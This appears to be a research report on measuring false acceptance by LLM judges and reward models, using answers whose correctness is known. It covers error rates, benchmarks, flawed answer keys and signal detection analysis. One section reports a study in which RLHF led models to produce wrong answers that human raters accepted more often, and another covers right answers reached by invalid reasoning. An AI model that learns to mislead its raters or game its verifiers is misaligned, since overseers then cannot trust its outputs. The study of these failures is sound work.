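# Measuring how often LLM judges accept wrong answers, using known-correct answers

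## How judges grade answers and how false acceptance is counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's answers. It receives a question and one or more candidate answers, and it returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect", a score, or a choice between two answers. Developers use judges in benchmarks, where the verdicts add up to a model's published score. They also use them in training, where the verdicts act as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the answers the judge graded highly. A judge that accepts wrong answers can therefore inflate a model's score or reward it for being wrong. Researchers measure how often judges accept wrong answers by giving them answers whose correctness is already known, mostly in mathematics, code and factual questions.

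Graders simpler than an LLM include matching rules, which compare the final answer with a reference answer (the one treated as correct), and test suites, which run a program and check what it does. Researchers use "verifier" for anything that decides whether an answer is correct, whether a rule, a set of tests or a model. Matching rules are brittle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a rule that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. An LLM can recognise that the two are equal, and it costs far less than a human grader.

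The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 grade chatbots' replies to open-ended questions and found that it matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. In an early count of false acceptance, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and passed a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials.

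### What a judge receives and returns

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark of LLM judges on programming tasks, describes a judgment as what a model outputs when given a task, one or more responses, and an instruction to judge them. The instruction determines the form of the output. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told their judges to reply to each trivia answer with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other instructions require a rationale and then a score, often from one to five. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a checklist of ten claims for each short science answer and asked for a yes or no on each claim.

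In reference-based judging, the prompt includes the reference answer, so the judge only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. In reference-free judging, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. The difference can be large. When Zheng and colleagues added a reference to the prompt, the number of answers GPT-4 wrongly passed fell from 14 of 20 to 3. Asking it to reason step by step without a reference reduced the number only to 6.

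Some outputs contain no usable verdict. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs, and about 9.7% of the judgments had missing or mismatched fields. Zhu lost 30 of 210 outputs in this way. Counting these outputs as rejections makes the judge look stricter than it is. Dropping them can also skew the results, because the failures may bunch together: Zhu lost all the answers to two of the fifteen questions. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to publish the rate of invalid responses beside the error rates.

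### Prompted judges, trained verifiers and reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose LLM with grading instructions. A trained verifier has had further training in grading. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes one training method. A model answers a question, and its answer is labeled 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong) by comparison with the reference answer. The model in training then sees the question and answer without the label, judges the answer, and earns a reward if its judgment matches the label. Some trained verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others give the verdict directly.

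A reward model is any model whose verdict or score serves as the reward in training, so a prompted judge or a trained verifier becomes one when a developer puts it to that use. Many reward models, however, output only a number. To build one, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers often add a small layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into a single score, r. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same question, in which one answer is marked as the better. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

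P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities. The added amount could even differ from question to question, because training never compares answers to different questions. A single score is therefore not a probability of being correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A score of 3 might belong to a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

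A judge that gives a one-word verdict accepts an answer by calling it "correct". A judge that gives a score accepts an answer when the score is above a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing it on labelled examples kept apart from those used to test the judge. The error rates depend on both the model and the cut-off, since lowering the cut-off lets through more correct answers and more wrong ones. A judge can also err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

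Many tests of reward models use rankings instead of a cut-off. The model fails if it scores a wrong answer above a right one. In *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random scoring succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) turns ordinary scores into rankings by comparing the scores of two answers to the same query. But ranking results do not show how often a judge accepts wrong answers. For example, a judge that gives the right answer 5 and the wrong answer 4 has ranked them correctly, but with a cut-off of 3 it has also accepted both.

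### The four outcomes of a verdict

When a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on an answer whose correctness is known, there are four possible outcomes: the judge accepts a correct answer, rejects a correct answer, accepts a wrong answer, or rejects a wrong answer. For example, a judge might grade 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and accept 96% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

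| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 576 | 24 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 676 | 324 | 1,000 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 100 out of 400, or 25%. It is also called the false-positive rate, and it equals one minus the true-negative rate (specificity). The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, here 24 out of 600, or 4%. It is also called the false-negative rate, and it equals one minus the true-positive rate (sensitivity or recall).

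A benchmark that relied on this judge would score a model at 67.6% accuracy when its true accuracy is 60%, because the judge accepted 100 wrong answers and rejected only 24 correct ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct such a score once both error rates are known.

Counting false acceptances requires deciding what "correct" covers. Most studies check only the final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false acceptance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which grade the final answer, from process reward models, which grade the intermediate steps.

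The false-acceptance rate is easily confused with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The first divides the 100 false acceptances by the 400 wrong answers, while the second divides them by the 676 accepted answers, which gives 14.8%. The second figure, which equals one minus precision, shows how far one can trust a "correct" from this judge, but it depends heavily on how many wrong answers the judge was given.

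*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two figures can differ. The researchers tested small LLMs on mathematics answers that a matching rule had rejected, so most of them were wrong, and included random guessing as a baseline. Random guessing accepts about half of the wrong answers in any pool, but its precision was 24% on one dataset and 7% on another because correct answers were scarcer in the second.

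One judge in the same experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, clearly rejected the great majority of wrong answers on a dataset named Skywork-OR1, even though its precision was only 52%, meaning that nearly half of the answers it accepted were wrong. It accepted 33% of the correct answers, and the coin-flip figure for that dataset suggests that about 18% of all the answers were correct. Out of 1,000 answers, it would have accepted about 59 correct ones and 55 wrong ones. About 820 of the 1,000 would have been wrong, so its false-acceptance rate was roughly 7%. This estimate is rough because the share of correct answers is itself inferred from random guesses.

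### How overall accuracy hides false acceptance

A judge's own accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. In the example it is 576 plus 300 out of 1,000, or 87.6%. If p is the share of correct answers, then

judge's accuracy = p × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-acceptance rate)

which makes it a weighted average, and the test set supplies the weights. The next table keeps the judge's error rates at 4% and 25% and changes only the number of correct answers.

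| Correct answers in 1,000 | Score the judge reports | Judge's own accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.1% | 77.1% | 70.1% |
| 600 | 67.6% | 87.6% | 14.8% |
| 900 | 88.9% | 93.9% | 2.8% |

With 900 correct answers the judge looks excellent at 93.9%, and it still accepts one wrong answer in four. A program that accepted everything without reading it would score 90% on the same set. (The reported score has also slipped slightly below the truth, because the 36 rejected correct answers now outnumber the 25 accepted wrong ones.)

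Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback, a false-acceptance rate above 75%. Their overall accuracy stayed high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge exactly at those two limits would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that accepted everything. Among the trivia judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, the number of correct answers accepted stayed fairly stable from the better judges to the worse ones, while the number of wrong answers rejected fell quickly. An overall error rate can also understate false acceptance. Zhu's judge erred on 4.72% of its verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

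Choosing the judge with the higher accuracy can also mean choosing the wrong one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that screened 1,000 responses for safety violations, of which there were 83. The first judge missed 20 violations and the second missed 36, which in this report's terms are false-acceptance rates of 24% and 43%. The second judge still had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 harmless responses.

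Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For the judge in the table it is 85.5% in all three rows. They prefer one number because, with two, one judge may be better on the first rate and another on the second, which makes it unclear which to choose. That is a fair reason when picking a judge, but for studying false acceptance, the average doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrong answers accepted or correct answers rejected. A judge that accepted 4% of wrong answers and rejected 25% of correct ones would also get 85.5%. Zhu recommends reporting both rates. They are also the starting point for distinguishing a judge that accepts too readily (a low decision criterion) from one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones (low discriminability).

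A test set needs enough correct and enough wrong answers to measure both rates precisely. Only wrong answers count towards the false-acceptance rate, so a set of 1,000 answers with 900 correct ones has only 100 that count. An observed rate of 25% then has a 95% margin of error of more than 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for 400 wrong answers. Errors that cluster on a few questions widen the margin further. Zhu accounted for this clustering and reported an interval of 5.5% to 15.5% for the 10.4% figure.

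The table also assumes that the error rates stay the same when the share of correct answers changes. Jain and colleagues similarly assume in one of their methods that a judge's error rates are the same across answering models, and they call this a strong assumption. A better model gives more correct answers, but its remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a reference-free verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one.

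## Why a known-correct answer gives cleaner evidence than human preference labels

Computing a false-acceptance rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. Much of the research on judges has instead used preference labels, which record which of two answers a person prefers. People can supply these labels for any question, without an answer key. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with such labels. Their agreement figure shows how often GPT-4 and people agreed, but not who was right when they disagreed.

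### What a gap between a judge and human raters can mean

Suppose a judge prefers long, confident answers more often than human raters do. The judge may be letting fluent mistakes pass, or it may have detected a real merit that the raters missed, such as the correct handling of an unusual case. The judge and the raters may also weigh the same merits differently, with the raters preferring a short answer to a complete one. Or the raters may simply be wrong. The data look the same under all four explanations, so collecting more labels would measure the gap more precisely without explaining it.

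Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons. The researchers then kept each judge's assessments of the qualities fixed and changed only how much each quality counted towards the overall choice, fitting these weights to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the fitting, so part of what had looked like poor judging was a difference in priorities.

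A question with one correct answer removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose a judge is asked only whether an answer to 17 × 24 is correct, and the answer is a neatly explained 418 instead of 408. Accepting it is an error, however clear, polite or well organised the explanation is, because the judge was asked only about correctness. Neither taste nor rater error affects this result, because the verdict is checked against the known answer rather than a person's opinion. An experimenter can also present 418 in several styles, and any rise in acceptance is a rise in error.

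Accepting a wrong answer shows that the judge made an error only if the answer key is right and the instruction tells the judge to assess only correctness. It does not show why the judge made the error. A judge that cannot do the multiplication and a judge that hardly checks it will both accept 418, and telling them apart takes further measurements.

### Raters who accept the same wrong answers

Rater error is the easiest of the four explanations to underestimate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is trained to imitate people's ratings, and a language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes the language model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

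The study used two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, a model received a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which was checked with a suite of tests, 34 on average. The reading raters were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who had three minutes per question. The programming raters were ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

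For the reading task, the researchers trained the model twice, once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments and once with one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate raters who tended to write a couple of simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted by raters, before RLHF | After RLHF |
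|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. Carelessness is also an unlikely cause, since raters spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

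*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had already studied models that tell people what they want to hear, but Wen and colleagues point out that its human studies used a prompt telling the model to deceive people. Wen and colleagues gave their own models no such instruction. Those models are now old and had only about seven billion parameters each, and the raters had limited time. The exact rates are specific to that set-up, but they show that paid, experienced raters can accept more than half of the wrong answers they are shown.

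Choosing a judge by its agreement with such raters can mean picking the worse judge. In the first row of the table, raters accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers after RLHF. A judge that rejected every wrong answer would agree with the raters on only 34.9% of them, while a judge that repeated all the raters' mistakes would agree on every one, leaving no disagreements to investigate.

Judges may well share some of these weaknesses, because developers train many reward models on people's preferences. In the programming task, human approval correlated more strongly with the crude two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may also still fail on unusual ones. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

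A panel of judges does not replace an answer key either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges' mistakes on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a labelled winner. The mistakes of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. If several strong judges approve a wrong answer, much of their agreement may come from a shared weakness.

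### How JudgeBench builds pairs that differ in correctness

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for judges, around correctness because they considered crowd workers unreliable on hard questions. They rank following the instruction first, correctness second and people's stylistic preferences third. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. When both answers address the question, the correct one should win, regardless of style.

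The test uses difficult questions whose answers a program can check. The knowledge questions come from college-level exams, the reasoning and mathematics questions from puzzles and competitions, and the coding questions from programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers dropped every question it always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, the two differ little in style, and a judge's preference for its own writing doesn't help it choose between them.

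Automatic checkers can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, so a judge could sometimes match the checker's label just by choosing the tidier answer. Tan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini check whether each answer was correct, and they discarded the answers on which it and the checker disagreed. This left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

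Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and must pick the correct answer both times, though one tie is allowed. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, one that flips a coin each time scores about 25%, and one with a consistent but arbitrary preference scores 50%, the level that Tan and colleagues treat as random. Scores below 50% therefore partly reflect inconsistency.

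The original results were poor. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when told to work out its own answer first, and 50.9% when asked only for its preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did best at 80.9%. Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, although the strongest reached 97% on the mathematics and coding parts of RewardBench. Tan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen much of that material in training.

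Newer models have since scored higher. In September 2026 Cao and colleagues reported 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none of them adapted to the benchmark. They used only a quarter of the pairs, so the small gap between the first two is weak evidence that Kimi-K3 is the better judge, and they tested no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The claim that strong judges hardly beat chance on JudgeBench is now out of date. But GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's wrong answers, and current judges have to grade the mistakes of much stronger models.

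A judge's score depends partly on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on the new pairs, slightly below its score on pairs built from its own answers. Claude's wrong answers were apparently harder to detect in general, and especially hard for Claude.

JudgeBench also does not fully meet a condition of the argument above, because its simplest prompt asked which response the judge preferred without mentioning correctness. A judge that chose the wrong answer because it was more readable still followed that prompt, and its choice is an error only if correctness comes before style. Few people would dispute that for mathematics and code. Like any ranking test, JudgeBench does not give a false-acceptance rate.

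### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, and some omit valid answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a matching program and GPT-5 to look for equivalents among the answers labelled wrong. They removed 16.4% of the set because those answers were correct. In some cases the key gave only one of several valid answers, and in others the original checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another notation.

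They also audited 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions in English paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and a second verified them, and 372 items (62%) needed a change. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions in PRM800K. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, mention a clinical benchmark in which at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Researchers tend to audit datasets they already distrust (BIRD had a bad reputation beforehand), so these figures can't be used to estimate the error rate of the average answer key.

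Even a moderate share of mislabelled answers can distort a false-acceptance rate. Let m be the share of "wrong" answers that are in fact correct. Then

measured false-acceptance rate = (1 − m) × true false-acceptance rate + m × (1 − false-rejection rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones. If 16.4% of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct, its measured false-acceptance rate will be 19.9%, and almost four-fifths of its apparent mistakes will be correct verdicts.

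The distortion grows as the answering model improves. Suppose an answer key rejects 2% of correct answers. If a model gets half of the questions right, about 2% of the answers marked wrong will be mislabelled. If it gets 95% right, about 28% will be, because it makes few real mistakes. This could explain some of the rise in false acceptance that researchers find with stronger answering models, but the only way to find out is to check the disputed answers by hand.

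Correct answers to short factual questions can also be marked wrong when the reference lists only one of several acceptable names. Weak test suites cause the opposite error by counting some broken programs as correct. The programs still labeled wrong are the easier ones to spot, so a judge's measured false-acceptance rate can be too low.

Checking only the cases where the judge and the answer key disagree will miss the mistakes they share. Shah and colleagues show how such mistakes can arise. They asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had since replaced, and used the publisher's index as the source of truth. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and sometimes also a line from a register of replacements from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. Of 24 wrong answers whose entries were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught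 23 without the register but only 1 with it. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. If the same register had been the answer key, all those missed errors would have been counted as correct verdicts. The effect isn't universal, since Shah and colleagues cite other work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Another weakness of a key that lists only final answers is that a solution can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read solutions from a small Qwen model trained only to get final answers right. They sorted the faults in solutions with correct answers into six kinds.

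| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a few values and declares the rule true for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct answer after confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
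| Harmless error | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some miracle steps may occur because the model remembers an answer from its training data and writes working to fit it. Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. The researchers describe the link between miracle steps and memory only as a correlation.

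Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only through faulty reasoning, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Mang and colleagues chose these problems because they tend to elicit faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

These solutions only slightly weaken the main argument, because they all belong to the group marked correct. A judge that accepts a wrong final answer has still made an error. The false-rejection rate is affected more. A judge that rejects a solution because it divides by a possible zero may have caught a flaw that the answer key doesn't cover, but the verdict still counts as a false rejection. Researchers can avoid this by telling the judge to consider only the final answer.

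Checking final answers is too weak a test of valid reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model found the correct final answer to 57.9% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the figure fell to 26.7%. But there is no answer key for reasoning, so Mang and colleagues used another LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had compared with human annotators. The annotators had set aside four problems that were too hard or whose solutions they weren't sure they understood. Judging whole arguments therefore means relying again on fallible raters, which the answer key was meant to replace.

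### Questions without a single correct answer

Many requests have no correct answer to put in an answer key. One of Cao and colleagues' examples is a request for the best home workout. One response advised seeing a doctor and a trainer, since the right routine depends on the person. The other listed exercises. All 19 judges found the list more specific, but 8 preferred one response and 11 the other. Six of seven human raters preferred the list. The seventh was not mistaken, because the raters were giving their preferences. Preference labels from users are the right evidence for finding out which response users would rather receive.

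Preference labels, unlike arithmetic problems, can also show how to correct a judge whose priorities differ from those of its intended audience. With 256 labels per dataset, Cao and colleagues raised four judges' agreement with the reference labels by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points just by changing how much each quality counted.

Many open-ended answers contain claims that are true or false, and an overall preference mixes judgments of those claims with taste. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5% of cases, but on which was more factually accurate in only 64.2%. Outside evidence could often settle a disagreement about accuracy, but a single preference label doesn't show whether there was one.

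Results from checkable tasks may not carry over to these mixed cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the leading models were more accurate than open-weight judges on RewardBench, but the advantage largely disappeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference labels about safety. The stronger judges may be no better there, or the labels may reflect tastes that extra ability doesn't help to predict. Error rates can shift even within one checkable task. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used test results to grade judges on software repairs by 35 coding agents, and the judges' error rates depended on which agent wrote the repair. A false-acceptance rate measured on mathematics is even weaker evidence of how a judge would treat an essay.

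Researchers can get some of the certainty of an answer key in less clear-cut tasks by controlling one fact at a time. Shah and colleagues gave judges the same answer, citing the same document, to two versions of a question with different dates. The answer was right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one, because the document had since been replaced. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have looked like an excellent judge on a test with only wrong answers.

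## Telling leniency apart from inability, self-preference and position effects

A judge that accepts a wrong answer may be unable to see the mistake, or it may be lenient. When a judge compares two answers, it may also favour the one it wrote or the one that comes first in the prompt. These causes call for different remedies. A stricter instruction can help a lenient judge, but it will make an incapable judge reject more correct answers without getting better at finding mistakes.

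### Measuring ability and leniency separately

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal, such as a tone in noise, is present. For a judge, the theory assumes that each answer provides some evidence that it is correct. Correct answers provide more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The judge accepts every answer whose evidence exceeds a threshold. It can therefore accept many wrong answers because the groups overlap heavily or because its threshold is low.

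If the evidence in both groups follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, the two acceptance rates are enough to separate these explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the formulas. For a judge they become

d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct answers) − z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for correct answers) + z(acceptance rate for wrong answers)]

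The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the groups apart. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the judge accepts answers readily.

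Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.64 and −0.25, so its sensitivity (d′) is about 1.90 and its criterion (c) is about −0.70. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, the judge would accept about 83% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones. So out of 100 wrong answers, it would accept about 17 even with a neutral criterion, and it accepts another 23 because its criterion is lenient.

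| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 | Fairly able, lenient |
| 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 | Barely able, neutral |
| 99% | 10% | 3.61 | −0.52 | Very able, somewhat lenient |
| 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 | Barely able, strict |

The first two judges have the same false-acceptance rate, but only the first is lenient. The last two also have the same false-acceptance rate as each other, although one is able and the other rejects almost everything. To distinguish them, you need a test that includes correct answers.

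A negative c is not always a fault. When most answers are correct, a judge is right more often if it gives doubtful ones the benefit of the doubt. If p is the share of correct answers, and both kinds of error matter equally, the criterion that maximises accuracy is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

For the judge in the first row, a criterion of −0.70 is ideal when about 79% of the answers are correct, but too lenient when half are wrong.

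Papers differ in their sign convention for c. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which measures how explanations affect judges, follows the convention above. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a more negative c means that a model overseeing another system's recommendations rejects them more readily. That paper's hypothesis is that a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation makes overseers reject more correct work, without necessarily lowering d′.

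### Where the two numbers can mislead

The assumption of equal spread matters because, without it, moving the threshold can change d′ even when the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose the evidence for correct answers averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, while the evidence for wrong answers averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 1 lets through 84% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. Lowering the threshold to 0 lets through 98% and 50%, which raises d′ to 2.00, so the judge appears more able. One pair of rates is not enough to detect this problem, but scores from one to five give four possible cut-offs, and d′ should be about the same at each if the spreads are equal.

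Rates near 0% or 100% are also a problem, because z of 100% is infinite. Zhu's judge had a false-acceptance rate of 10.4% and a false-rejection rate of 0.1%, which give a d′ of about 4.3 and a c of about −0.9. The 95% interval for the false-rejection rate ran from 0.0% to 0.3%, and d′ would be 4.0 at 0.3% and infinite at exactly zero. A common fix adds half an acceptance and half a rejection to each group before calculating the rates, but the result then depends on the size of the test. A judge that accepts all of 50 correct answers has a z of 2.33, and one that accepts all of 500 has a z of 3.09.

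Both numbers also average over questions that may differ greatly. In Zhu's experiment, 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. The judge clearly erred towards acceptance, but the wording of a few lines may explain some of this, rather than a general tendency to accept.

Changing a judge's instructions can show whether its leniency changes separately from its ability. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of prompt, rating scale and model. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but replacing the shortest prompt with a long, detailed one cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Leniency differed even more between models, with rates of 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on items the paper labels "near-agreement".

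A stricter prompt can also damage a judge's ability, as Usami, Hara and colleagues point out in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026). They gave judges pairs of answers that met the same number of checklist requirements, where the right verdict was a tie, and pairs in which one answer met more. Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner between equal answers 25.8% of the time, but never did so under a strict prompt. When the answers differed by one requirement, however, the strict prompt also cut how often it found the better one, from 94% to 50%. It called the missed cases ties. Usami and colleagues consider this consistent with a more cautious threshold, but two prompts and so few difficulty levels are not enough to rule out a loss of ability. On 102 new items, the strict prompt again lowered the share of correct choices, from 82.4% to 58.8% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 87.3% to 79.4% for the newer Qwen3.6-35B.

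### The guessing model in *Judging the Judges*

Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency with a simpler model in 2024. They assumed that a judge applies the grading criteria properly with probability P_c, in which case its verdict is right. Otherwise it guesses without regard to the answer, and says "correct" with probability P_+. The two acceptance rates are then

acceptance rate for correct answers = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

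acceptance rate for wrong answers = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that P_c is the difference between the rates. P_+ is the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by 1 − P_c. A judge that guesses evenly has a P_+ of 0.5, and a higher value indicates leniency.

The study used 400 questions from TriviaQA. Nine models answered them: three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model, each with and without chat training, and GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven LLMs then graded every answer, with the accepted answers in the prompt. The researchers treated human verdicts as correct. Three people first graded 1,200 of the answers and agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, so a single person graded each of the rest. Because people rarely disagreed about whether an answer was right, these were favourable conditions for LLM judges.

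The next table shows the published estimates for six judges, with the acceptance rates, d′ and c that follow from them.

| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 10% | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% | 3.4 | −0.5 |
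| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 19% | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 23% | 2.6 | −0.5 |
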